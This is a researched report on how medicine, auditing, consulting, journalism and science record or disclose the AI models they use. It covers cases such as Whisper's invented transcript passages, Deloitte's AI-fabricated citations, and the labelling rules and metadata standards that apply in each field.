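
The best-known case of invented text in medical transcription involved Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran recorded interviews through it and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Some described violence. The researchers could identify the invented passages because they still had the recordings.

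In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla had built its scribe on Whisper, although OpenAI had warned against using the model in high-risk settings. More than 30,000 clinicians were using the scribe. Nabla said it knew about the problem and was addressing it, but it also erased the original audio, citing data safety. A doctor who doubted an old note therefore had no recording to check it against.

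In this case, naming the speech-recognition model, Whisper, would have led a reader to the research on it, whereas "Drafted with Nabla" would not have. With the audio gone, though, the name could only give the reader a reason to doubt the note, without showing whether any particular sentence was invented.

Koenecke and colleagues' figure is a poor guide to today's scribes because they tested Whisper in 2023, and OpenAI released newer transcription models in March 2025. Clinicians in the Veterans Health Administration's study, published in 2026, still reported invented content in several specialties, but omissions now seem more common. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribes in which omissions made up roughly three quarters of all errors.

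Omissions make deleting the audio more serious. A clinician may notice an invented symptom, but nothing on the page marks a missing one. Suppose a patient says she mentioned chest pain, and the signed note omits it. If the draft mentions the pain, the clinician removed it. If the pain is in the transcript but not in the draft, the language model dropped it. If it is missing from the transcript too, only the recording can show whether the speech recognition failed or she never said it.

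Drafts can be useful even without the audio. Guo's team had earlier compared AI drafts at Irvine with the notes that clinicians signed, and found recurring kinds of edits, such as corrections of fact and changes to how certain a diagnosis sounded. In the later interviews, a clinician explained the changes in certainty: "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". A hospital that keeps only signed notes can't find such patterns, because those notes don't show what clinicians changed.

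There are still good reasons to delete recordings. The recordings capture relatives and others who never agreed to take part, and Kuhn notes that stored audio, transcripts and drafts may become relevant in lawsuits. Deletion can also simplify consent. The Singapore hospital did not require explicit patient consent for routine use of Note Buddy, partly because the scribe stored no audio.

Keeping the draft is easier to justify than keeping the recording, because the draft usually contains much the same private information as the signed note. California requires police to keep their AI drafts, but AB 3030 does not require clinics to keep theirs.

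### What patients have said

Patients seem to like AI scribes, but researchers have asked them little about disclosure. Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, surveyed 2,202 patients at Stanford after visits in which a clinician had used one. Of these, 70.1% found the scribe helpful, 73.6% would like the clinician to use it again and 18.9% would not. Clinicians had to tell patients about the recording beforehand, and patients could refuse it.

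The survey had no questions about privacy, trust, the accuracy of the notes, or what patients wanted to know about the software. About 60% of the respondents were 70 or older, and the researchers did not know how many patients had ignored the survey, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. In Singapore, none of the 39 patients whom Tan and colleagues surveyed expressed discomfort with the scribe, but this does not show that they were content not to know which model it used.

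Kuhn suggests that patients might reasonably want to know whether the clinic records the audio, how long anyone keeps it, who can listen to it, whether a company will train its models on it, and whether they can refuse without affecting their care. Patients can't answer any of these questions from the model version, but the product's name helps with some of them because patients can use it to find the right company's data policy.

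## What do auditors and consultants record about the AI they use?

An auditor checks a company's accounts and publishes a short opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The evidence behind that opinion stays in the audit file, a private record of what the auditors did, what they found and who reviewed it. Regulators' guidance on AI in auditing concerns this file rather than the published opinion.

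### The experienced auditor test

International Standard on Auditing 230 (ISA 230) sets the test for an adequate audit file in Britain and many other countries. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the UK edition. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) requires the file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence they obtained and how they reached their main conclusions. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

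The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of listed companies in the United States, applies nearly the same test. Its *AS 1215* also requires firms to keep the file for seven years.

Neither ISA 230 nor AS 1215 mentions AI models. ISA 230 includes "the audit methodology and tools used" among the factors that determine how much to record, while the similar list in AS 1215 leaves out tools. Whether an auditor needs to record the model version therefore depends on what another auditor would need in order to understand the work.

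Suppose an auditor has a language model search 400 contracts for leases, and it flags 30. The auditor reads those 30 and confirms that each contains a lease. The contracts are then the evidence, and another auditor could follow the reasoning without knowing which model did the search. But if the auditor also concludes that the other 370 contain no leases, that conclusion rests on the model. Another auditor could judge it only by knowing which model the team used and how well it had performed when the firm evaluated it. In that case the test seems to require recording the model's version, or at least a reference that leads to it.

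Recording the model's version would not be enough on its own. Under AS 1215, an auditor who checks every 40th sales invoice can identify the sample by recording its source, starting point and interval, so that anyone could pick out the same invoices. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, so the lease file would also need the prompt and the list of contracts that the model returned. ISA 230 lets auditors leave superseded drafts of working papers out of the file, so an audit team could discard an AI tool's first draft, whereas California's police have to keep such drafts.

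### Versions, updates and monitoring

Under the FRC's *AI in audit* (June 2025), the file for a tool that performs audit procedures should normally contain "the version number of the tool and model used, as applicable". A reader can then look up that version on the firm's central list of approved releases. The file should also cover any changes the team made to the tool's configuration and the data or prompts they entered. American court orders and medical rules rarely call for any of these details.

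A firm can omit the tool's version number in several cases, such as when its software blocks every version except the latest approved one and the firm documents that control centrally. An inspector could still work out the version from the date of the work, because the FRC expects firms to keep a central history of when they approved and retired each version. But that history might not show a change of model if the tool's version number stayed the same.

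For a tool bought from a vendor, the FRC expects the firm to document which versions the vendor supports and whether, how and when it will update them. If a tool changes continuously and has no identifiable version numbers, the firm must instead explain how it makes sure the tool remains suitable. Tools that only draft working papers or answer questions about the firm's methods may not need to appear in the file.

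The FRC also accepts less documentation when the team checks all of a tool's output against the cited sources, for much the same reason that the 30 confirmed leases need no model version. This guidance is not binding. The FRC assesses firms only against the auditing and quality management standards, and it warns that too much documentation takes time that could be better used.

Alongside the guidance, the FRC published its *Thematic review* (2025) of how the six largest firms certify automated tools before auditors use them. The review has a section on maintaining and monitoring the tools afterwards.

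The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) gives more attention to updates. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance recommends that firms watch for updates to the models inside their tools, including third-party updates, and control whether and how those updates reach auditors. A firm may choose to recertify a tool if an update materially alters its performance, though it would first have to know about the update and test its effect.

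The 2026 guidance also suggests monitoring the quality of a tool's output, its patterns of failure and the effect on audit quality. A firm that did this and recorded model versions could notice if errors became more common after an update. AS 1215 has no equivalent, even in the edition that takes effect on 15 December 2026.

In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uses a language model to summarise a company's board minutes and find the parts that matter most. The auditor notes in the file that a generative AI tool helped to focus the review, and explains how the output affected the rest of the work. The firm keeps everything else centrally. An inspector who opened only that file would learn that AI was used and for what purpose, but would have to ask the firm for the model version.

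### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consultants also write reports that other people act on, but what they must record about AI depends largely on the client's contract. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, one of the largest audit and consulting firms, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. This system of rules and software automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* puts the fee at A$440,000.

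Deloitte (2025) later told Australia's Department of Finance that DEWR had agreed to the use of AI for one part of the work, analysing the system's code. The tools for this were built on a language model and hosted on DEWR's own cloud account. Shortly before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house assistant, MyAssist, for what Deloitte called "publishing related tasks". They used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations in the required style.

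Three days before the final report was due on 4 July 2025, an official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems in an email that DEWR (2025) has released. Several footnote links led to "page not found" errors, while others only contained a stray space.

On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* told DEWR that a welfare academic had found many errors in the report. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. Five days later the journalist raised problems with the report's account of *Amato*, a case about a welfare debt. Deloitte had quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that contains no such paragraphs, and had used the citation of an unrelated migration case. DEWR's staff looked up each source in the references and marked the ones that needed review.

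Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that AI tools had produced the false citations. Its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte also said it had told DEWR the cause. DEWR (2025) disputed this in a letter six days later, writing that "at no point" had Deloitte attributed the errors to AI. DEWR also noted that Deloitte had admitted not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked it to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte agreed.

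Deloitte delivered a corrected edition on 26 September. Its appendix, quoted by Malay Mail (2025), disclosed the use of a tool chain based on "Azure OpenAI GPT – 4o". In October Deloitte Australia's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to DEWR in a letter. In it, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes", but did not mention AI. A third edition with further corrections replaced the second in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

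### What did naming GPT-4o achieve?

Deloitte's disclosure that it had used GPT-4o did not explain the false references. When Deloitte sent DEWR the corrected edition, it wrote that the methodology sections now recorded the agreed tool chain, which it had used to analyse code. It did not list a similar addition for the tools used for the citations.

| Tool | Task | Model named by Deloitte | Listed as an addition to the corrected edition |
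|---|---|---|---|
| Tool chain on DEWR's cloud account | Analysing code | GPT-4o | Yes |
| MyAssist | Shortening the case summary and completing citations, together with ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | No |
| ChatGPT | The same tasks as MyAssist | None | No |

Readers of the appendix can't tell which model produced the invented books. It might equally have been GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo or whichever model ChatGPT was running. Deloitte doesn't appear to have published a version for any of them.

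The model's name also came too late to help anyone find the errors, which readers had discovered by looking for the sources, and it did not affect who was responsible. DEWR wanted its money back because the report was poor and Deloitte had not told it about the AI. Both complaints would apply whichever model Deloitte had used.

The disclosure was more useful for the review's code analysis, which nobody had complained about. Readers learned that AI had helped to analyse the code of a system that penalises jobseekers, and they can't check that work by searching a library catalogue. If the disclosure had given the exact version, another expert could at least have looked for known weaknesses in how that version analysed code.

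If Deloitte had told DEWR in July that AI had completed the footnotes, the officials who noticed broken links would have had a reason to check whether the sources existed. For the citations, that disclosure would have been more useful than the model's name was in September.

The public learned little from the official announcements. An earlier version of DEWR's web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the corrected edition as containing "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Accounting Times reported that Deloitte had not confirmed whether AI caused the mistakes, although Deloitte had already done so in its confidential letter to the Department of Finance. That letter became public through a freedom of information request.

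### What consulting contracts now require

Australia had model contract clauses on AI before the errors came to light. They required suppliers to get the buyer's approval for AI, check its output and keep detailed records, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. But agencies did not have to use the clauses, as Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* three days before the date of Deloitte's report.

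The Department of Finance has since added AI clauses to the order forms for its panel of approved consultancies. Most federal departments must use this panel, and DEWR had hired Deloitte through it. In a notice to suppliers, the Department of Finance said the clauses would help agencies understand and manage suppliers' use of AI, so the Deloitte case may not have been the only reason for them.

Under the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), an agency either forbids AI or approves particular systems for particular purposes. The order must name each system ("e.g. ChatGPT, Copilot") and describe what it will do, how much of the work it will affect and what government data it will receive. The consultancy remains fully responsible for the work and must check the output, keep detailed records of the AI use and give them to the agency promptly on request. *Schedule 6* does not require the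 model's name or version.

These terms would have required Deloitte to get approval for MyAssist and ChatGPT as well as for the code analysis. Its staff might still not have asked, since they had already overlooked their own firm's policy. The duty to hand over records looks more useful, because DEWR could have demanded them as soon as the journalist called. By then the final report was seven weeks old. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* warns that under the earlier model clause, a supplier has to provide records only while it is using AI for the client. The new order form has no such limit.

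The form also doesn't require a consultancy to report a change in the model behind an approved product. DEWR has a stricter rule for organisations that use AI to deliver its services. They must monitor and report changes to an approved system's function. The consulting clauses were still in force in July 2026. That month, the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) reminded agencies that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

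The US General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, proposed an AI clause in March 2026. Within 30 days of winning a contract, contractors would have to identify every AI system used in the work, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* warns that the clause might cover firms that only use AI in their work as well as those that sell it. A list made in the first month would not reliably show which model wrote the final report a year later.

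### Who can see the record

A court filing goes to the judge and the opposing side, and the public can usually read it too. That let Damien Charlotin build a worldwide database of invented citations without asking law firms for their files. An audit file has far fewer readers. The readers mentioned in AS 1215 are the audit team and its supervisors, a successor auditor, inspectors, and advisers to the company's audit committee or to a party in an acquisition. If two firms use tools that share a faulty model, each could find the fault in its own files without ever learning that the other had found it too.

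Only the regulators routinely see files from competing firms. To compare models, the FRC could ask each large firm for its central list of versions and its monitoring results instead of opening every file. Such comparisons may take a while because, according to the audit software vendor DataSnipper, inspections lag about a year behind the audits, and early uses of generative AI were mostly for productivity tasks rather than audit procedures.

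Consultants' records are even harder to compare, because no inspector routinely collects them. Under the Australian order form, the firm keeps its internal working papers by default and gives its AI records only to an agency that asks for them. Deloitte's explanation became public because its client was a government, subject to freedom of information law. If MyAssist also invented sources in reports for private companies, outsiders would have no similar way to find out.

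## What do newsrooms disclose about the models behind a story?

Readers see only the finished text of a news story, so they depend on the newspaper to tell them whether AI helped write it. American newspapers rarely disclose this. Neither the European Union's new labelling rule nor New York's proposed one requires newspapers to name the product or model.

### What newsrooms promise

The Guardian announced in 2023 that it would publish significant AI-generated elements only with a senior editor's permission and would be open with readers when it did. In 2024 the New York Times promised to tell readers how it made its work and, when it made substantial use of generative AI, how human oversight limited the risks. The Associated Press told its journalists in 2023 to treat AI output as unvetted source material. It has since published Spanish translations with a note that an editor prepared them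 using a generative AI tool.

These are all use disclosures. The Associated Press's note is the most informative, because it also explains what the AI did and that an editor was involved. But a reader who spotted a mistranslation couldn't tell which product or model had produced it. Words such as "significant" and "substantial" also give editors a lot of discretion. An editor might reasonably decide that readers needn't know about an AI-suggested headline.

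Many smaller newspapers have not published an AI policy. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, looked for AI policies at 200 American newspapers and found them at only 14. Twelve of the 14 allow AI. The other two, the New York Post and the University of Michigan's student newspaper, prohibit AI-generated content, and the student newspaper can fire staff who produce it. One of the 12 policies that allow AI requires journalists to verify AI output and to disclose "the use of AI and its limitations to their audience". An editor could make that disclosure without naming the tool.

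The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) reports the complaint that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them.

### How often newspapers disclose AI use

Russell's team collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a program that estimates the likelihood that AI wrote a text and labels it human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, for a total of 9.1%.

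The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any AI use. Some of the other 193 newspapers may not have broken any promise, since AI may only have polished a reporter's sentences. Pangram also flagged an article from each of the two newspapers that prohibit AI-generated content. Someone may have broken the rule, an outside contributor may have used AI, or Pangram may have been wrong.

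False alarms probably explain few of the flags. The researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms. Pangram's maker reports a much lower false-alarm rate, but two of the study's authors work for the company, so the test on old articles is better evidence.

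On a test set of 1,000 articles, a second detector, GPTZero, matched 98.4% of Pangram's human-written labels but only 78.4% of its AI-generated ones. Russell and colleagues think the two programs differ mainly in how they treat mixed text. Detectors can also miss AI text. When the researchers machine-translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, Pangram's scores fell by 13% on average. The 9.1% is therefore a rough estimate for the summer of 2025. The low rate of disclosure is more reliable because the researchers read the articles themselves, although they used Pangram to choose them.

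Pangram flagged AI use in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, perhaps because bilingual newsrooms use AI to translate. It also flagged 81% of weather articles from Advance Publications, which owns several regional news sites. Advance is one of the few owners that disclose AI use for a particular kind of story.

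A newspaper that wants to name the model may not know which one was used. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of other articles, and most of the authors were occasional contributors rather than staff. An editor has to ask a senator or chief executive which product they used, because there is no other way to find out. A reporter can also quote AI text unknowingly. Pangram classed one Calexico Chronicle article as human-written but flagged a quotation in it as AI-generated, and the reporter had probably received it in that form.

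The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and five of those labelled human-written. Pangram's labels allow this comparison between AI and human text but do not identify the model, and newspapers had disclosed almost nothing, so nobody could tell from these articles whether one model invented more quotations than another.

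### The European Union's labelling rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required a use disclosure for text that AI generated or altered and that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The publisher must disclose that the text is "artificially generated or manipulated".

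In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly to include politics, public health, consumer safety, and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. An AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision would count, and so would a lifestyle article on diets and disease if AI had altered parts of it. A consultant's AI-edited advice to a client on complying with regulations would not count, because the consultant doesn't publish it. Readers must be able to see the label at the start of the text without special software, so a sentence in a website's terms of use isn't enough.

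Most established newspapers will rarely need the label, because the Act exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, as long as a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission's definition of human review requires someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling, having a second AI system review the text, or merely having an editorial policy does not qualify. If an editor compares an AI summary with the original article, corrects a figure and approves the summary, the newspaper can publish it without a label. If a colleague then has AI rewrite the approved summary, the labelling exemption lapses, presumably until an editor checks the new version.

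The newspaper must also make it easy to find contact details and the name or role of whoever holds editorial responsibility. A reader who finds a mistake in an exempt article can therefore learn whom to complain to, but not whether AI was involved. California's rule for medical messages similarly lets a clinician's review replace the disclosure. Replacing disclosure with review is sensible if the review happens, but readers can't tell whether it did.

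Publishers can show that they comply by using a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in final form on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (European Commission, 2026) includes a commitment on human review and editorial control for published text, and a free EU icon for labels. Publishers who don't sign must show compliance another way, and the Commission warns that regulators may ask them for more information. News organisations can rely on their existing editorial processes. A careful newspaper would therefore have reason to record who reviewed an AI-written article and when, but little legal reason to record the model version.

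Article 50 separately requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark discloses that AI generated or altered the content. A publisher can't use it in place of a visible label, because readers would need software to detect it.

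### New York's bill

New York's legislature has passed the FAIR News Act, which would require labels on AI-generated news. Its Senate sponsor, Patricia Fahy, presented it as a way to protect public trust in reporting, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice at the top of anything "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI, or a spoken notice at the start of audio. The attorney general could sue violators, and a court could fine them $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

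The notice would be another disclosure of AI use. The bill's first version would also have required employers to give news workers a description of the AI system and a summary of its purpose, but the legislature dropped that requirement. Staff would have been better placed than readers to use this information, since they have to catch the system's mistakes.

The New York bill exempts content eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only human authorship, so this exemption depends on how much a person contributed creatively, whereas the EU exemption depends on whether a person checked the substance. If a reporter verified every fact in an AI-written story but changed nothing, the story could go unlabelled in the EU but would probably need a label in New York. If the reporter instead rewrote the story thoroughly without checking the facts, New York might exempt it and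 the EU would not. The EU test is better for readers worried about errors.

The bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on 4 November 2026, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. She objected that it would also have covered artistic and expressive content and might have violated free-speech protections, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

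Opponents of the FAIR News Act also worry that state officials could threaten editorial independence by dictating what newsrooms publish. The free-speech objection is stronger here than it was against judges' standing orders, because a newspaper isn't asking a court for anything. The copyright exemption may help the bill's defenders, since it would spare much of the creative work Hochul was worried about.

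### Recording the model inside an image

A newsroom can also record the model in a picture's metadata, which is information that a file carries alongside the image itself. Picture desks have long used metadata for captions and credits. In November 2025 the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, added four fields for AI-generated images. Here is how a designer might fill them in for an invented illustration of a town hall:

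| IPTC field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| AI System Used | Google Gemini |
| AI System Version Used | gemini-2.5-flash-image |
| AI Prompt Information | "Watercolour of a small town hall at night, no people" |
| AI Prompt Writer Name | Dana Ortiz |

These entries disclose the model's version and part of its configuration. According to IPTC's *Draft for public comment* (2025), one purpose of the fields is to let people compare how different systems, or versions of a system, interpret the same prompt.

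The designer could meet the standard with much less, however. The IPTC defines the first field as "the AI engine and/or the model name" and gives plain "ChatGPT" as an example, so a product's name is enough. The version is needed only "if known". The IPTC has added similar fields for video, and its *Video Metadata Hub v1.7 released* describes both the system and its version as optional. Anyone with suitable software can later change the entries without leaving a trace.

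A standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, makes such changes detectable. An image generator that supports the standard attaches a record to each picture it creates. The record contains the action ("created"), the name of the software, a hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents) and the generator's digital signature. If the designer then crops the town hall in an editing program that supports C2PA, the program adds a second signed record, which gives the action as "cropped" and names the program, and links it to the first. A reader's software can check the signatures and recalculate the hash, which will no longer match if someone has altered the picture without recording the change.

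The signature on a C2PA record shows who made the record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may still be vague. It often names a product, and any version number may belong to the application rather than the model. At most, the record can be relied on for a tool disclosure.

Both kinds of metadata are easy to lose. Websites and social networks often discard them when they resize an image, and a screenshot creates a new file without them. IPTC's *Photo Metadata* calls the loss of rights information as images move between systems a particular concern, and information about AI can disappear in the same way. Some images never had the metadata, because the generator doesn't support the standards or the designer left the fields blank.

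Recording which software contributed is even harder for text than for photographs. A photograph usually remains a single file from the agency to the page, but a reporter may draft a story in one program and paste it into the newspaper's publishing system, where a sub-editor rewrites it. Pasting normally carries over the words and formatting but no record of the software that produced them. Even if a C2PA record survived, correcting one comma would break the match with its hash unless the publishing system recorded the edit and signed again. A story that two models had helped to write would also need a separate entry for each passage.

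Russell's team suggests a simpler method for text, in which reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use as they write. These could include the model version, if the product displays it. Readers would see them only if the newspaper published them, and it may hesitate to do so because readers tend to trust a story less once they learn that AI helped write it.

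## What must scientists report about the models they used?

Scientists already describe their instruments so that others can repeat the work, so a paper seems a natural place to name a model's version. Under guidelines for medical research, scientists should report the version when a model analyses the data or is being tested. Most publishers ask for less when a model only helps with the writing, and in most journals few authors disclose anything.

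### When the model is an instrument

Suppose that in section 1's invented study of 10,000 discharge notes, GPT-4o marks 600 patients. A year later another team gives it the same notes and prompt, and it marks 750. The provider may have pointed the name to a newer release, or the same release may have answered differently. Van-Lane and colleagues cite evidence that models' behaviour has changed within months while their names stayed the same, and that outputs vary between runs even under settings meant to prevent it. If the first paper gives the version and the provider hasn't withdrawn it, the second team can run the notes through that version and see whether the gap remains.

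MI-CLEAR-LLM is a checklist for studies that test language models in healthcare. Park (2024) calls it critical to report the model's name, version and manufacturer and the exact date of the queries. The checklist also covers how the researchers handled randomness in the model's answers. In an updated version, Park (2025) describes the checklist's items as a minimum. Under TRIPOD-LLM, a longer checklist published in July 2024, researchers should report the model's name, its version and the date when its training ended. For some studies of closed models, they should also report when they ran the models.

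The date of the queries is partly a backup for the model version. If a paper identifies the model only as "GPT-4o", a reader who knows the date may be able to look up which release that name referred to at the time, but only if the company has published when the name switched from one release to another.

A reporting checklist can include the model's version and still leave it unclear which release was used. Mese, Akinci and Kocak (2026) present REFINE, a reporting standard that experts agreed on for medical studies of language models and similar systems. Its online form gives "5" and "GPT-5-2025-08-07" as examples of an acceptable version, and only the second identifies one fixed release. But REFINE also includes the release date, which would usually show which release the author meant.

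When a vendor doesn't reveal the exact version, as some don't, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends reporting whatever version label the vendor provides, the exact dates of use and any changes the vendor announced during the study. It also advises researchers to keep the inputs and outputs where they can, or at least a representative sample of the outputs, and to list it as a limitation if the vendor doesn't promise to keep the version stable. Saving the outputs may be the most useful step, because other scientists can still examine the 600 marked notes after the model is no longer available.

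### How many papers give the version?

Most medical papers on language models seem to fall short of these checklists. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Every study named its model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 35.8% gave the date of access, and 22.8% reported how many times the researchers asked the model each question.

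Many of these studies measured how well a model read scans or answered radiology questions, so the missing version affects their main result. GPT-4 appeared in 153 of them, and that name covered several releases. A hospital reading about GPT-4's accuracy may not be able to tell which release achieved it. The 27.6% figure depends on a strict definition of "version" and would be much higher if "GPT-4" counted as one.

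Reporting did not improve after TRIPOD-LLM appeared. The share of studies that reported the exact model version was 26.6% before and 28.7% after, a difference that could easily be chance, while the share that printed their full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence against checklists, because the later group covers only about five months. Many of the researchers in that group had probably finished their experiments before they could have read TRIPOD-LLM, and they could not recover a version number or date they hadn't written down.

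### When the model helps with the writing

Publishers broadly agree that an AI system can't be an author, that the human authors answer for everything in the paper, and that they should disclose substantial help from AI. They disagree about where the disclosure belongs, as a comparison by Van-Lane and colleagues shows:

| Publisher or organisation | Where authors disclose AI use |
|---|---|
| International Committee of Medical Journal Editors | Cover letter, and also the methods (research uses) or acknowledgments (writing help) |
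| Committee on Publication Ethics | Methods or another suitable section |
| Springer Nature | Methods, or an alternative if the paper has no such section |
| *Science* | Cover letter and acknowledgments |
| Elsevier | Separate declaration just before the references |
| Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Acknowledgments or main text, depending on how much AI contributed |
| IEEE, the engineering society | Acknowledgments |

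Anyone counting disclosures has to allow for these differences. Readers don't see cover letters, and a search of the acknowledgments would miss Elsevier's declarations.

The rules also differ on what authors must name. IEEE wants the name of the AI system and the parts of the paper it affected. ACM requires authors to disclose AI-generated content "fully", but its sample sentence begins "ChatGPT was utilized to generate sections of this Work", which names a product but not a model. The editors' panel described by Yan and colleagues showed similar differences among statistics journals. The *Journal of Data Science* asks for the tool and its version, the American Statistical Association asks which part of the submission AI helped with, and the *Annals of Statistics* had no AI-specific rule in August 2026. *JAMA*, which has the longest list of required details, also forbids authors from using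 AI to draft opinion articles, letters and replies to reviewers.

Van-Lane and colleagues note that publishers generally exempt corrections of spelling and grammar. Wiley requires disclosure when AI substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript. An author who asks a chatbot to "improve" a paragraph may find it hard to tell whether the result is a correction or a substantial edit.

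Most leading journals now have a policy on AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals ranked in the top quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure, and the rest had no policy that the researchers could find. By October, almost 800 more journals required disclosure.

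### What computer scientists expect and what they write

In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Arati Mohapatra and Danish Pruthi compared computer science's rules, expectations and habits around AI disclosure. They found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 top conferences. Of those, 29 are closely based on the policy of a large professional society, most often ACM's.

Mohapatra and Pruthi also examined the policies of four societies: ACM, IEEE, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Association for Computational Linguistics. All four policies date from 2023 and have changed little since. Mohapatra and Pruthi write that none gives specific guidance on what a disclosure must contain. That seems a little harsh on IEEE, which has a rule about naming the system, but as Van-Lane and colleagues describe it, the rule doesn't mention the version.

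The two researchers then asked 109 computer scientists what a disclosure should include. 71% wanted the authors to accept responsibility for the result, and 62% wanted to know how much humans had supervised the AI. Fewer than half wanted the name of "the AI model or system". The survey had no separate option for the version, so some who chose this option may have considered "ChatGPT" specific enough.

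Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that respondents saw little point in naming the model because only a few commercial models are in wide use and they perform about equally well. That view is reasonable for grammar correction but less convincing for synthetic data, whose flaws may come directly from the model that generated them. Respondents rated the need for disclosure highest for synthetic data, at 4.02 on a scale from 1 (never necessary) to 5 (always necessary), compared with 2.96 for writing or editing code and less than 2.5 for polishing text. The ratings rose when AI did most of the work with loose human supervision.

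The 109 people in the sample were under 27 on average. Of these, 70 had at most three years of research experience, and 86 worked in India or the United States. Editors, or scientists who have tried to repeat someone else's study, might care more about the model.

Mohapatra and Pruthi collected 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences to see what authors write. ICLR, a machine learning conference, encouraged a separate section on AI use for its 2026 meeting, and 64% of the 19,525 submissions contained a statement. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, let authors disclose AI use in the paper or in a submission checklist, and 40% of the 3,216 papers it accepted in 2025 had a statement. In some statements, authors declared only that they had not used AI.

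The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find and classify the statements. In checks on samples of 100, its results agreed almost perfectly with those of human readers on whether a paper had a statement, and agreed well on what the statement contained.

Authors mostly disclosed the uses of AI that readers care least about. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the text and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. This may be because far more authors use AI for editing, but they may also be more willing to admit that use. Most respondents wanted authors to accept responsibility, but only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements did so.

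The same three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It lists what the AI did and did not do, and accepts full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that the papers had no authors in common, and an AI detector classed the text as AI-generated. They call the statement comprehensive, but it mentions only "an LLM" without naming even the product. Fewer than 1% of the ICLR statements were copies of this one, but they show how easily authors can satisfy a disclosure rule without describing their own work.

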